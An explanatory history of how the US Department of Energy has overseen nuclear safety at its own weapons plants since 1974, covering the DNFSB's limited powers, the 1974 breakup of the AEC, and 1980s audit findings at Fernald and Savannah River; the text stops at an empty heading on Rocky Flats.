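# Self-regulation of US nuclear weapons facilities since 1974

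## The weapons plants and the agencies that have overseen them

The United States makes, maintains and dismantles its nuclear warheads at sites that belong to the US Department of Energy ("the Department"). The Department hires the companies that run these sites, and it also writes and enforces the nuclear safety rules they must follow. This is self-regulation, because the same body is responsible for running the sites and for regulating their safety. Since 1975 a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has licensed commercial reactors, which it neither runs nor promotes. The weapons plants have no such regulator for nuclear safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or "the Board"), which Congress created in 1988, can inspect the plants, publish its findings and advise the Secretary of Energy, who heads the Department, but it cannot give orders.

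### The sites and their work

The first stage of a warhead holds a plutonium core, called a pit, surrounded by explosives. The second stage can contain uranium and lithium. The weapon also needs tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays fast enough that the plants must keep replacing it. Most of the plants' work is making, handling or storing these materials, or cleaning up after them.

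Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs warheads and makes pits in its Plutonium Facility. The Department wants it to make at least 30 pits a year. A second pit plant, under development at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, should add 50, which would bring the total to the 80 a year the government requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). Workers at Savannah River already extract tritium from irradiated rods, recycle it from used reservoirs and load it into new ones. The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes the uranium parts and stores enriched uranium. Pantex, near Amarillo, Texas, assembles and dismantles warheads and stores pits. The Nevada site, where the government once exploded test weapons, now hosts experiments that use plutonium and explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

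Hanford, in Washington State, had nine reactors that produced 64 metric tons of plutonium over 40 years, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a Library of Congress history. The site is now being cleaned up. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, made warhead components during the Cold War and has since closed. Some of the waste from weapons work goes to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository 2,150 feet down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It has taken plutonium-contaminated waste since 1999 and is the only site in the country that accepts such waste for disposal.

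Weapons plants pose different hazards from power stations, where the chief concern is the fuel in the reactor core. According to Offenhauer, the danger at a weapons plant depends as much on what workers are doing with the material, whether they are heating it, dissolving it, or working on it with high explosives in the same room. Decades of production also left millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste in tanks, which adds to the hazard.

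The weapons complex employed more than 115,000 people at the end of the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service put the figure at just over 57,000 in 2024, across eight main sites. In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) instead lists 11 sites with "defense nuclear facilities", the legal term for the plants and waste stores that the Board oversees. The list includes cleanup sites such as Hanford but leaves out a factory in Kansas City that makes only non-nuclear parts.

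The government owns the sites, but companies and universities run them under contract. Triad National Security, a consortium of Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California, runs Los Alamos, and PanTeXas Deterrence runs Pantex. The Army started this practice in 1942, when it hired private corporations to build and operate the first bomb plants, and every later agency has kept it. Federal employees are few by comparison. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs weapons work, has about 2,000 at headquarters and in its field offices, and Congress caps the number.

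The term "self-regulation" is slightly inexact, because the Department regulates a contractor. But the contractor is doing the Department's own work, and the Department needs that work finished. Offenhauer found that the same dependence had weakened enforcement decades earlier. An agency could in theory cancel the contract of a company that ignored its safety orders, but it relied on that company to meet its production goals.

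### The line of agencies

Self-regulation is older than the agencies that now practice it. The Army officers who led the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, answered to no outside safety body. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both production and safety. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 because it no longer trusted one agency to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power, but it separated the two roles only on the civilian side.

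| Began work | Body | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Army's Manhattan Engineer District | Built the first weapons plants and managed their safety itself |
| January 1947 | AEC | Ran and regulated the weapons plants; from 1954 also promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power |
| January 1975 | Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) | Inherited the weapons plants, along with responsibility for their safety |
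| January 1975 | NRC | Inherited the AEC's regulation of civilian nuclear power |
| October 1977 | The Department | Replaced ERDA; has owned and regulated the weapons plants since |
| 1989 | The Board | Advises the Secretary of Energy, under a law of 1988 |
| 2000 | NNSA | Runs weapons work as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department |

Some accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's, date the end of the AEC and the start of ERDA to 1974, the year of the act. Throughout these moves, responsibility for the weapons plants' safety passed only from one operator to the next.

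The Department's Office of Environmental Management, which handles cleanup, oversees Hanford and the New Mexico repository rather than NNSA. The two offices share responsibility for Los Alamos, Savannah River and the Nevada site. NNSA took over primary responsibility for Savannah River in October 2024.

### One broken sprinkler system

Suppose the sprinklers in a plutonium room fail a test. A regulator, an internal overseer and an adviser might all send inspectors and notice the fault, but they differ in what they can do next.

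A fire there could endanger people outside the building, because hot air can carry plutonium particles out. The contractor at Los Alamos estimated the possible exposure in a 2024 draft safety basis, the documented analysis of a facility's hazards and of the controls that must be in place before it may operate. The draft treats the sprinklers as a top-tier safety system for the first time. Without controls, a fire after a severe earthquake would expose people offsite to an estimated radiation dose of 257 rem. With the sprinklers and the other controls working, the estimate falls to about 7 rem, below the Department guideline of 25 rem. The case for running the building therefore depends partly on working sprinklers. DNFSB (2025) objected that the analysis rests partly on assumptions nobody can verify, though its staff judged the set of controls adequate overall.

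The contractor can be the first to stop work. A safety basis comes with operating limits, which prescribe what staff must do when a listed system goes out of service. In 2026 a duty officer at the Los Alamos tritium building put the facility on standby outside working hours, after both branches of its tritium treatment system went down. Operations staff restored one branch and resumed normal work three days later. The spare branch had been out of service for about a year, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week ending June 26, so the operating limits had evidently not been enough to get it fixed.

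The operating limits also depend on the right people hearing about a fault. In May 2026 workers at the Plutonium Facility blocked a ventilation duct during a fan replacement, and nobody told the operations center. According to DNFSB, staff there found out the next day, took the steps the limits required and declared a violation against their own facility. So in the sprinkler case, the operations center must be told first.

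The internal overseer for Los Alamos is NNSA's local field office, one of several teams of federal specialists who, according to NNSA's *Locations* page, mostly work beside the plants they supervise. The field office approves the safety basis and can attach conditions. In 2026 it approved a revised safety basis for the Plutonium Facility with conditions, most of which concerned fire protection and related topics, according to DNFSB (2026). Headquarters offices also do their own reviews. The Department can order the contractor to fix the sprinklers, because the contract binds the company to the Department's safety requirements. As the plant's owner, it can also keep the room closed until the repair is done. But everyone with these powers works for the organization that has to deliver the pits.

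The same organization can also accept substitutes for sprinklers. Workers at the Plutonium Facility handle plutonium in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. The Department's standards specify automatic fire suppression for these gloveboxes, but most have none. Around 2017, site management agreed to have a specialist evaluate the fire hazards of the work and recommend other protections instead. That could be a sensible substitute if someone does the evaluation each time the work changes. DNFSB inspectors counted four preventable glovebox fires since the start of 2023 in work that had not been adequately evaluated. In the latest, in June 2026, a crew left a furnace running unattended and returned to find smoke and flames. DNFSB reported that the fire burned itself out, injured nobody and spread no contamination.

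When a private plant licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs a repair, the company has to make it, but the NRC, as an outside regulator, can order the work and suspend the license if the company refuses. The NRC inherited these powers from the civilian side of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), along with procedures that let outsiders take part. Offenhauer lists a right to comment on proposed rules, a right to request a hearing when a license changes, and review by the courts. On the weapons side, the AEC relied on internal orders, or directives, which bound a contractor only through its contract and which the agency could change without public notice. The Department of Energy still uses directives, though it now has formal federal regulations as well. The larger difference is that the NRC, unlike the Department, does not need what the plants it regulates produce.

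The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect the weapons plants but has no regulatory power over them. It keeps resident inspectors at five sites, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Department of Energy briefing (Sosson 2026). An inspector at one of these sites might well hear about a sprinkler failure the day it happens. The Department must by law give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to its facilities, staff and information, and the Board posts its inspectors' weekly reports online. After the glovebox fires, the inspectors "discussed a concern with site management", and most of their exchanges over safety problems begin the same way.

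DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) gives the Board formal powers it can use when discussion fails. The Board can make a binding demand for a report from the Secretary of Energy. It can also issue a formal recommendation, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject. If the threat is imminent or severe, the recommendation also goes to the President, who makes the decision. The Board cannot order repairs, close a room, or delay construction of a new plant whose design it thinks unsafe.

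In October 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) told the Secretary of Energy that many safety projects at the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos were running well behind, including work to help the fire suppression system survive an earthquake. It asked for a briefing within a year, and every year after that until the projects were complete. The Board could require these briefings, but it had no power to set a deadline for the work.

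If the Department denies a written request from the Board for information, both must report the denial to the congressional defense committees. In April 2026 the Board warned the Secretary that it would take a set of unresolved access requests to Congress that July (DNFSB, 2026). The warning had only one signature block because the Board, which should have five members, had been down to one since the previous October, as Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported.

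### Operator and regulator

The U.S. Code explicitly recognizes the Department's double role, describing the Secretary, whom the Board advises, as "operator and regulator of the defense nuclear facilities". Congress added those words in January 2013, long after the arrangement began. In the 2026 report to Congress, Secretary Chris Wright similarly called the Department "regulator and owner".

Congress debated outside oversight of the plants in the late 1980s, and there are three main positions on whether the Secretary of Energy should both run the plants and regulate their safety. Some want an outside regulator, either the NRC or a new body, that can set binding rules, enforce them and stop work. They argue that an agency responsible for delivering warheads will compromise on safety when the two conflict. Others would leave regulation with the Department, on the grounds that it knows these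 unusual hazards best and is accountable for the nuclear deterrent if a plant stays shut. Under the third position, which Congress wrote into law in 1988, the Secretary keeps the decision, but independent experts can examine anything they need to and require the Secretary to answer them in public.

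## Why the 1974 breakup left weapons production out

When Congress split the AEC in 1974, it kept a distinction it had made twenty years earlier between private and government-owned plants. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned every reactor and nuclear production plant in the country, and the AEC set the safety rules for all of them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors but required them to get a license from the AEC. Offenhauer describes licensing as a way for the public to keep some control over plants it did not own. The weapons plants still belonged to the government, so Congress exempted them from licensing and left the AEC to regulate them as before.

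### What licensing changed

The exemption made little difference at first. In the mid-1950s the AEC had few clear standards for commercial or weapons plants, and its staff judged safety case by case, relying on what experts could agree on. The same experts often reviewed both kinds of plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside scientists, reviewed every proposal for a power reactor and occasionally reviewed the reactors at Hanford and Savannah River that made material for weapons. The committee accepted early military reactors without a containment structure, the sealed shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, because they were in remote places and had filtered ventilation, but it later called for containment at commercial reactors.

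Over the next decade, licensing transformed the civilian side. The AEC had to defend its licensing decisions, so it needed written standards. It began to publish draft regulations for comment and then issue binding ones. The first, in 1962, covered where a company could build a reactor. The AEC also tightened its standards on radiation exposure, reactor pressure vessels and emergency cooling.

In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from its operating staff and put the regulators under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. Utilities then began ordering many more reactors, with 52 on order by November 1966, and the AEC expanded its regulatory staff to handle the applications.

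Licensing also gave outsiders the right to comment, request a hearing and go to court, and these rights later continued under the NRC. In the early years the hearings mostly helped win local support for new plants. By the early 1970s opponents of nuclear power were using them to delay plants and raise their cost.

None of this reached the weapons plants. The AEC did bring its specialists in radiation protection, fire safety and industrial safety together in one division in 1959, and staff collected their standards in a manual. But these standards were mostly internal orders, and staff were slow to produce them, so in the meantime contractors relied on their own experience. Even when an order did appear in a contract, according to Offenhauer, the company tended to treat it as one of several "'goals' to be met over time". The AEC had too few qualified people to inspect the plants and make the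 companies comply.

People living near a weapons plant had no license hearing to attend, and a lawsuit was a poor substitute. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016), a law review article, describes the obstacles to suing a federal agency over the dangers of its own work. The government is immune from most lawsuits unless it has agreed to be sued. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows some suits, but not over decisions within an agency's discretion, such as how much risk to accept. It also allows only compensation after harm has occurred, so a court cannot use it to stop dangerous work. Johnson's examples are risky scientific experiments, but the limits apply to federal agencies in general.

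### What Congress wanted to fix

The bill that abolished the AEC began as an energy bill. In June 1973 President Nixon proposed merging the AEC's research and production programs with energy research from other parts of the government. That November, with fuel running short, he asked Congress in a televised address to pass this part of a larger reorganization quickly. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the bill's two main purposes were to bring federal energy research together in a single agency and to improve the regulation of nuclear power, partly by separating regulation from promotion.

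The argument for a separate regulator was about the commercial industry. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the subcommittee that handled the bill, accepted that one agency might have needed to both promote and regulate nuclear power when it was new. But the industry was now becoming one of the largest and most hazardous in the country. Offenhauer records that Ribicoff told the Senate it was difficult to determine "where the commission ends and the industry begins".

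According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, the AEC's regulators received $54 million of the $386 million the agency budgeted for developing and regulating civilian reactors in fiscal year 1974. Their share had risen from under 4% in 1969 to 14%, but they still depended on the development side for the researchers and laboratories they needed to check a reactor's safety. The committee also expected the industry to grow from 43 reactors to 1,000 by 2000.

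The senators treated the weapons program as the model for preventing the theft of bomb material, and complained that commercial plants and shipments were less well guarded than military ones. Major General E. B. Giller, who ran the AEC's weapons programs, told them that some time after 1980 private companies would hold more plutonium than the government, even counting the plutonium in weapons. From this point of view, the commercial industry was the growing danger, and the weapons plants were already under control.

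But the conflict of interest Ribicoff described also existed in the weapons program and was arguably worse there, because the AEC owned those plants and needed their output. Much of the evidence that safety had suffered came out only in the 1980s.

### How the act divided the AEC's work

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The NRC received the AEC's licensing powers, regulatory staff and existing regulations. ERDA took over the rest, including the weapons plants. Congress had designed ERDA as an energy research agency, but according to preliminary figures, it spent $1.54 billion on weapons work, more than a third of its budget.

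The act did not put everything ERDA owned beyond the NRC's reach. Section 202 lets the NRC license a few kinds of government facility. The administration's original bill covered future demonstration reactors that supplied power to a utility, and future disposal sites for high-level waste from commercial plants. The Senate Committee on Government Operations widened both categories. Its version divided the government's facilities like this:

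| Government facility | Safety regulator |
|---|---|
| New reactors meant to show that a design could work commercially | NRC |
| New facilities for long-term storage of high-level waste | NRC |
| Existing waste stores | ERDA |
| Research and test reactors | ERDA |
| Weapons plants | ERDA |

The reasons for these exceptions were mostly commercial. The committee wanted the NRC's staff to learn about new reactor designs early so they could license the commercial versions faster. It also expected commercial reactors to be producing more high-level waste than government ones by sometime in the 1980s. A new long-term store would need a license even if it held the government's own waste.

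The committee left the existing waste tanks with ERDA, even though some were leaking by 1974 and it noted that most of the leaking waste came from weapons programs. An AEC advisory panel had warned in 1948 that the disposal methods then in use would create the gravest of problems if they continued for decades. The NRC has licensed some other government facilities, including some that operate for the military, but according to Offenhauer none of them was involved in weapons production.

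The Senate Committee on Government Operations proposed an internal check on the nuclear work that the NRC could not license. ERDA's assistant administrator for environment and safety would inspect and audit the whole agency, including the weapons program's materials and facilities. The committee called this "especially imperative" for noncommercial nuclear work because the new commission would have no jurisdiction over it. But the assistant administrator could only evaluate and recommend. The head of ERDA made the decisions and was also responsible for keeping weapons production going.

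The office does not seem to have become the check the committee intended. In a passage Offenhauer quotes, Joseph DiNunno, later a member of the Board, wrote that the office largely supported the managers who ran the programs. It oversaw compliance with safety rules, but it also sponsored biomedical research, developed pollution controls and worked on waste and transportation.

The breakup widened the gap in oversight between civilian and military plants in two ways. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards moved to the NRC, where it worked almost entirely on commercial plants, and ERDA could choose whether to ask for its advice. The Senate committee, alarmed by 861 abnormal events at nuclear power plants in 1973, also added new reporting duties. Staff at licensed plants and their suppliers would face penalties if they failed to report serious defects, and the regulator would have to tell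 the public about abnormal events within days. Because these duties covered only licensed facilities, the weapons plants did not have to give the public a comparable account of what went wrong.

### Possible reasons for the omission

Congress knew it was leaving out the weapons plants. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote that ERDA would carry out its military work "in much the same manner as is now the case in the AEC", and it understood that the new regulator would have no power over that work. The committee did not explain why the arrangement should continue, so any account of its motive is an inference.

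National security is the obvious possible reason for leaving weapons production out, because the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 both put defense first. But the committee's 1974 report does not say that an outside regulator might hold up production, a concern that opponents of full regulation raised in the late 1980s. Congress did consider who should run the weapons program. The 1974 act ordered a study, due within a year, of whether to transfer it to the Defense Department or another agency, but did not require the study to cover who should regulate the plants' safety.

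Secrecy would also have made outside regulation awkward, since licensing involves public hearings and published documents. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had been reviewing weapons reactors for years, so outside experts could examine at least some of the plants without revealing secrets. Secrecy may have mattered more because it kept the public from learning about the plants' problems, leaving fewer people with a reason to ask for a regulator.

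A simpler explanation is that the AEC had no weapons regulator to transfer. The act moved the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions", and the AEC had never licensed a weapons plant. Congress could leave the plants as they were without doing anything new. Bringing them under the NRC would have meant ending an exemption that had stood since 1954 and writing standards for plants whose work was very different from a power station's. This explains a good deal, but not everything, because Congress was willing to extend licensing to government facilities when it saw a reason to, as it did in section 202, and its reasons mostly concerned commercial power.

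Hardly anyone was pressing for the 1974 breakup to include the weapons plants. The public's main worry about the weapons program had been fallout from open-air tests, and Offenhauer found that this worry faded after a 1963 treaty banned those tests. Critics of nuclear technology then concentrated on commercial plants, where they could get a hearing.

The witnesses before the Senate Committee on Government Operations fit the same pattern at its seven days of hearings on the bill between December 1973 and March 1974. They included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Friends of the Earth. By the committee's account, the environmental and citizens' groups feared that ERDA would favor nuclear power over other sources of energy, and they wanted the new commission to have enough power to regulate the industry. The account mentions nobody who proposed an outside regulator for the weapons plants,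 although Giller and an assistant to the Secretary of Defense testified on the last day. A witness could have raised the idea without the committee recording it, but it was not in the bill that the committee approved by ten votes to none.

The evidence fits inertia better than a deliberate security exemption. Congress was trying to fix civilian nuclear regulation, the law already treated the weapons plants separately, and there was little pressure to change that. Concern for national security may explain the lack of pressure, but that is a guess about motives people did not state.

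Johnson reaches a similar conclusion about the difficulty of suing agencies over dangerous experiments, arguing that Congress never intended the gap between the two main laws on the subject. Both laws date from 1946, before federal agencies did much large-scale science. That account fits the weapons plants less well, because by 1974 the Senate committee could see the gap in their oversight and chose to fill it with an official inside ERDA.

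### The 1977 act

ERDA lasted less than three years. Energy policy was still scattered across the government after the 1973 oil embargo, and President Carter wanted to put it under a single Cabinet department. Congress created the Department of Energy, which opened on October 1, 1977. Like the 1974 act, the new law responded to the energy crisis. It transferred ERDA's weapons plants to the Department and left both production and safety with the same agency. Congress did require an assistant secretary to keep weapons work apart from the Department's other programs.

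The AEC had dealt only with nuclear matters, whereas the Secretary of Energy also took over non-nuclear energy programs from several other departments. In the same year, Congress disbanded the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had promoted nuclear power as well as overseeing it, but for three decades it had been the only committee in Congress responsible for both the civilian and the military programs.

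## The case for an outside regulator: the record from 1975 to 1989

By the mid-1980s, critics in Congress and in environmental groups wanted an outside regulator to take over nuclear safety at the weapons plants from the Department. They argued that Presidents and Congress judged the Department mainly on whether it delivered plutonium, tritium and warheads. The military would notice a missed delivery within the year, while neglected maintenance might do no visible harm for decades. Managers who had to choose between production and maintenance would therefore tend to protect production, even if they meant well. Secrecy hid these choices from the workers and neighbors who bore the risk, so they could not object. Advisers could object, but the same managers decided whether to take their advice.

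If they were right, the record should show that managers left known hazards in place while production continued, and acted mainly when outsiders took an interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* (1987) reported that critics were already saying the Department allowed shortcuts that commercial plants could not take.

### Twenty-one audits and the Fernald plant

Much of the evidence came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between 1979 and 1987, it issued 21 reports on safety, health and the environment in the weapons program, many of them requested by Senator John Glenn of Ohio. Offenhauer found that GAO consistently said the people overseeing safety needed more independence. Safety competed with production for money in the Department's budget, and GAO concluded that safety suffered.

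J. Dexter Peach, a senior GAO official, summarized this work for Glenn's committee in March 1987 (Peach 1987, *Environmental, Safety, and Health Aspects of the Department of Energy's Nuclear Defense Complex*). He explained that the auditors had examined the safety analyses for eight facilities. The Department had never approved some of these analyses. Others barely compared the plant with its design criteria, and the analyses used different assumptions about serious accidents. Members of Congress who already suspected trouble had requested much of this work, so it shows that problems were widespread but not how the plants compared with similar ones elsewhere.

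The clearest case of production taking priority over safety was at Fernald, a uranium-processing plant in Ohio. The Department considered closing it in the 1970s and stopped investing in it, so the equipment became obsolete. In the early 1980s, the worn-out plant had to meet higher production goals. Peach told the senators that, according to the Department's own documents, Fernald's managers had emphasized production over workers' safety and health.

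Fernald shut down in December 1984, after the Department disclosed that too much uranium dust had escaped through the ventilation system over three months. Glenn's hearings, which began the next year, revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Great Miami River valley over three decades, and that nobody could document the whereabouts of another 337 tons of a uranium compound. The missing tons may not have escaped, but the plant's operators evidently kept poor records of a hazardous material.

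During the Senate debate of 1987, the Department's defenders conceded that the plants' environmental record was terrible, but argued that their safety record was a separate matter. They called the safety record good or even "excellent", citing rates of accidents, injuries, lost workdays and radiation violations, and a fall in workers' radiation exposure since 1974.

GAO found contaminated groundwater at eight of the nine sites it reviewed in 1986, but much of the pollution at the weapons plants came from waste disposal practices that dated back to World War II. By 1987 environmental regulators had authority over such waste, so the pollution was a weak argument for a new nuclear safety regulator.

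But injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of rare, severe accidents. A reactor with inadequate emergency cooling can run for years without hurting anyone. Injury rates also leave out cancers that appear decades after exposure. Offenhauer reports that studies sponsored by the Department had found higher death rates from cancer and other diseases in 12 groups of its radiation workers, though the evidence was still limited. Some witnesses distrusted even these studies, because the Department controlled nearly all research on the subject and had an interest in the results.

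### The Savannah River reactors

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the normal coolant drains away, an emergency system has to remove that heat before the fuel melts. Running the reactor at higher power leaves more heat to remove, so the emergency system's capacity limits the power at which operators can safely run it.

Glenn's committee reported in 1987 that four reactors at Savannah River had run between 1979 and 1986 at power levels "substantially higher" than the emergency cooling could handle in an accident. GAO's *Management and Safety Issues Concerning DOE's Production Reactors at Savannah River, S.C.* (1987) found only that the reactors had spent about six years at a power level that "may have been unsafe" if an accident occurred. Du Pont, which ran the site, cut power by 26% in 1986 after a review raised doubts about the emergency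 cooling.

The cut turned out to be too small. In February 1988 the Department reduced power at one of the reactors by more than 10%, the third cutback in 14 months. Site managers called the reduction routine. Others said it happened only because Du Pont's own scientists insisted on it after finding a fundamental error in the calculations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Again Cuts Carolina Reactor Power*. By August the Department was limiting the reactors to about half their design power.

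No accident tested the emergency cooling, so nobody knows how close the reactors came to disaster. The episode supports the critics on timing, because the Department began to reduce power only in late 1986, when a Senate committee and a panel of outside scientists were both examining the reactors. It is weaker support for an outside regulator, because neither group could order the Department to do anything and the contractor's staff found the later error.

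The outside scientists belonged to a 16-member panel that Secretary of Energy John Herrington had requested after a Soviet power reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. Most had worked on the safety of commercial or naval reactors. They visited sites and reviewed the Department's orders, safety analyses, incident reports and audits. The resulting National Academies report, *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors*, published in October 1987, covered three reactors at Savannah River and the N-reactor at Hanford, the only large American reactor that resembled Chernobyl's.

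The panel found that these reactors were not unstable in the way that Chernobyl's was, but that they were aging badly and that nobody knew how they would behave in some severe accidents that commercial plants had to be able to withstand. The panel was also unsure whether the reactors' filters could make up for the lack of containment structures in a major accident.

The panel also suspected that stress and corrosion had cracked some of the Savannah River reactors. Du Pont was looking for cracks by eye, although GAO reported that the NRC and the commercial industry preferred ultrasonic testing. The company did not plan to start even partial ultrasonic tests until 1988.

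The panel's criticism of the Department's management bears most directly on self-regulation. Headquarters and the field offices had relied "almost entirely" on contractors to identify safety problems and propose solutions, partly because the contractors had more technical expertise. The panel concluded that the Department was not adequately handling its combined production and safety responsibilities. These findings are stronger evidence than most of the congressional testimony, because the Department had asked for the study and the panel members knew how other reactors operated. However, the study covered only four reactors, not the plutonium and uranium plants where much of the weapons work took place.

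### Two responses to Three Mile Island

The best comparison between the two systems comes from the aftermath of the accident at Three Mile Island, a commercial nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a series of small equipment failures and operator mistakes caused about half of a reactor's core to melt. The accident caused no major release of radiation, but any reactor operator could learn from it, and the NRC and the Department both oversaw reactors.

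The NRC put inspectors at every site it licensed and focused far more on operator training. It also told companies to improve their emergency plans, radiation protection and operating records. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and shared lessons among them.

The Department set up a committee under John Crawford, one of its senior nuclear officials and later a member of the Board. The committee was to assess training at the Department's reactors and identify lessons from the Three Mile Island accident, according to *Public's right to information* (1981), an assessment of the same reactors. It reported in March 1981, two years after the accident. In the passages Offenhauer quotes, the committee found that headquarters had not updated its nuclear policies to reflect the NRC's new requirements. It also found that the Department had no coordinated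 program for applying the lessons of the accident, only "isolated corrective measures" at some reactors, and that the Department lagged behind the commercial industry in setting clear requirements for choosing and training operators.

Crawford had little reason to exaggerate his own department's failings, which makes his findings more credible. But they cover only reactors, not the whole weapons complex, and they concern rules and training rather than accident rates.

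The two systems also faced different pressures in those years. The accident happened at a commercial plant, so the public and a presidential commission turned first to the NRC. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, so the NRC could concentrate on how existing plants operated.

The weapons plants grew busier during a buildup that began with President Carter's last defense budget and continued under President Reagan. The Department's 1985 budget was about the same size as Carter's for 1982, a little under $13 billion, but it doubled spending on nuclear weapons and halved spending on areas such as energy conservation. A Board employee later recalled that during busy periods the plants concentrated on making weapons parts and put off maintenance and upgrades.

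The buildup makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from the form of regulation. Critics of self-regulation could fairly answer that the buildup supports their case, because a regulator with no production targets would have had less reason to let safety work wait. But the NRC never had to decide whether to hold up warhead production while a President was demanding more of it, so the comparison cannot show what the agency would have done.

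Three Mile Island is also an awkward example for the critics, because it happened under an independent regulator. In its *Overall Conclusion*, the Presidential Commission on Three Mile Island called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organization, practices and, "above all", attitudes. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known about many of the problems behind the accident for some time but had not considered most of them important. By 1986 members of a House panel were complaining that business as usual had returned.

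Independence had not made the NRC vigilant. The stronger argument for an outside regulator is that the NRC corrected itself faster once an accident exposed its failings, although a public investigation and the industry's fear of another accident also helped.

### The P-reactor restart

Operator training was still a problem at Savannah River nine years after Three Mile Island. On August 7, 1988, Du Pont restarted the P-reactor after a four-month shutdown for earthquake repairs. The reactor still held a large amount of tritium, some of which had decayed into helium-3, a gas that holds back the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. The calculation of how far the operators would need to withdraw the control rods left out this effect and contained other errors.

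The operators had to move the rods much further than predicted. The discrepancy was about one and a half times as large as any before it at Savannah River. Peach (1988), in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.*, told Congress that NRC guidelines would have required the staff of a commercial reactor to assess such a discrepancy immediately, and to shut down if they could not explain it. Savannah River's procedures gave no guidance. The operators kept raising the power until it reached 90% of the authorized level. The reactor could not sustain that level, and they shut it down early on August 9.

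The Department's local office approved another restart the same day. It relied on a Du Pont analysis that nobody else at the company or the Department had reviewed, and the head of the office's safety branch told GAO that his staff lacked the expertise to check it. Six days later the Department learned that the discrepancy was twice as large as it had thought.

Herrington had created a new safety office at headquarters in 1985 to be more independent of production. The office sent a team, which recommended shutting down the reactor. The team then withdrew the recommendation, and its members told GAO they had felt "backed in a corner" to support the view others in the Department had reached. The Assistant Secretary who ran the office had been ready to order a shutdown but decided against it when the team changed its position. The reactor shut down on August 17, after the local office sent Du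 Pont a strong letter and the company proposed stopping.

Peach concluded that the events had not endangered workers or the public, but GAO was concerned that the staff had gone ahead without understanding what the reactor was doing. The Department's 1981 review after Three Mile Island had recommended that operators learn more about reactor technology, and the Department's inspectors repeated the advice in 1986. Du Pont had provided some training by 1988, but a program comparable to those in the commercial industry was not due to begin until the second half of 1989. Peach blamed the delay on what the Department called "higher priority work".

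One of the Department's senior safety officials took a similar view in a memo that September, comparing some managers' attitude toward reactor safety to the attitude in the space program before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. The memo shows that people inside the Department could recognize the problem, even though, as in August, they found it hard to act on it.

### Advice and secrecy

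The auditors and scientists who documented these problems did not necessarily want a regulator. GAO asked for an organization independent of the Department, which could be the NRC or a review panel. The Academy panel recommended a committee of outside experts to advise the Secretary. One bill before Congress in 1987 would have put the plants under the NRC, while others proposed new bodies with varying powers. Witnesses who wanted a body with binding powers therefore had to show that advice alone did not work.

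Supporters of a strong oversight body gave several examples of agencies rejecting safety advice. In the late 1950s, the government's reactor safety advisers called containment domes "essential" at the N-reactor, but it never got them. A 1966 study known as the Trumble report called for major safety reforms, and the agencies in charge kept it from the public for 21 years. Both examples come from Offenhauer's account of the supporters' testimony, so they may leave out the agencies' reasons for rejecting the advice.

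In its 1981 report *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, GAO urged the Department to create a separate safety office that would report to a top official. The Department disagreed, but created one four years later, after an internal review had called its safety and environmental work "a disgrace". GAO also recommended, in 1981 and again in 1986, that outsiders review the plants' safety analyses. The Department replied that another level of oversight would provide no additional assurance.

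The Department of Energy did accept some advice quickly. GAO (1986) recommended that it complete and approve safety analyses for all its high-hazard facilities, and the Department reported that it had done so by September 1987. This example supports its defenders, who argued that Herrington had made it much more responsive to advice. But by then Chernobyl had happened and Congress was considering taking away some of the Department's independence, so the Department had unusually strong reasons to listen.

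The Department also set up the advisory committee that the Academy panel had recommended, but did not always keep it informed. The committee's chairman learned of the P-reactor problem from a newspaper reporter, seven days after the Department knew. The chairman said Congress might need to give more power to the independent board it was then considering.

Secrecy could hide trade-offs between safety and production for decades. In December 1989 Glenn's committee published a report on the early years of the weapons program, mainly from 1947 to 1954. According to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989), an AEC advisory committee knew enough about radiation releases at Hanford in October 1948 to be concerned about workers' health, but decided not to recommend a temporary closure. Glenn said that the program had exposed many workers to possible danger without warning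 them. Those decisions predate the Department by decades, so they are evidence about the system it inherited rather than about its own managers.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

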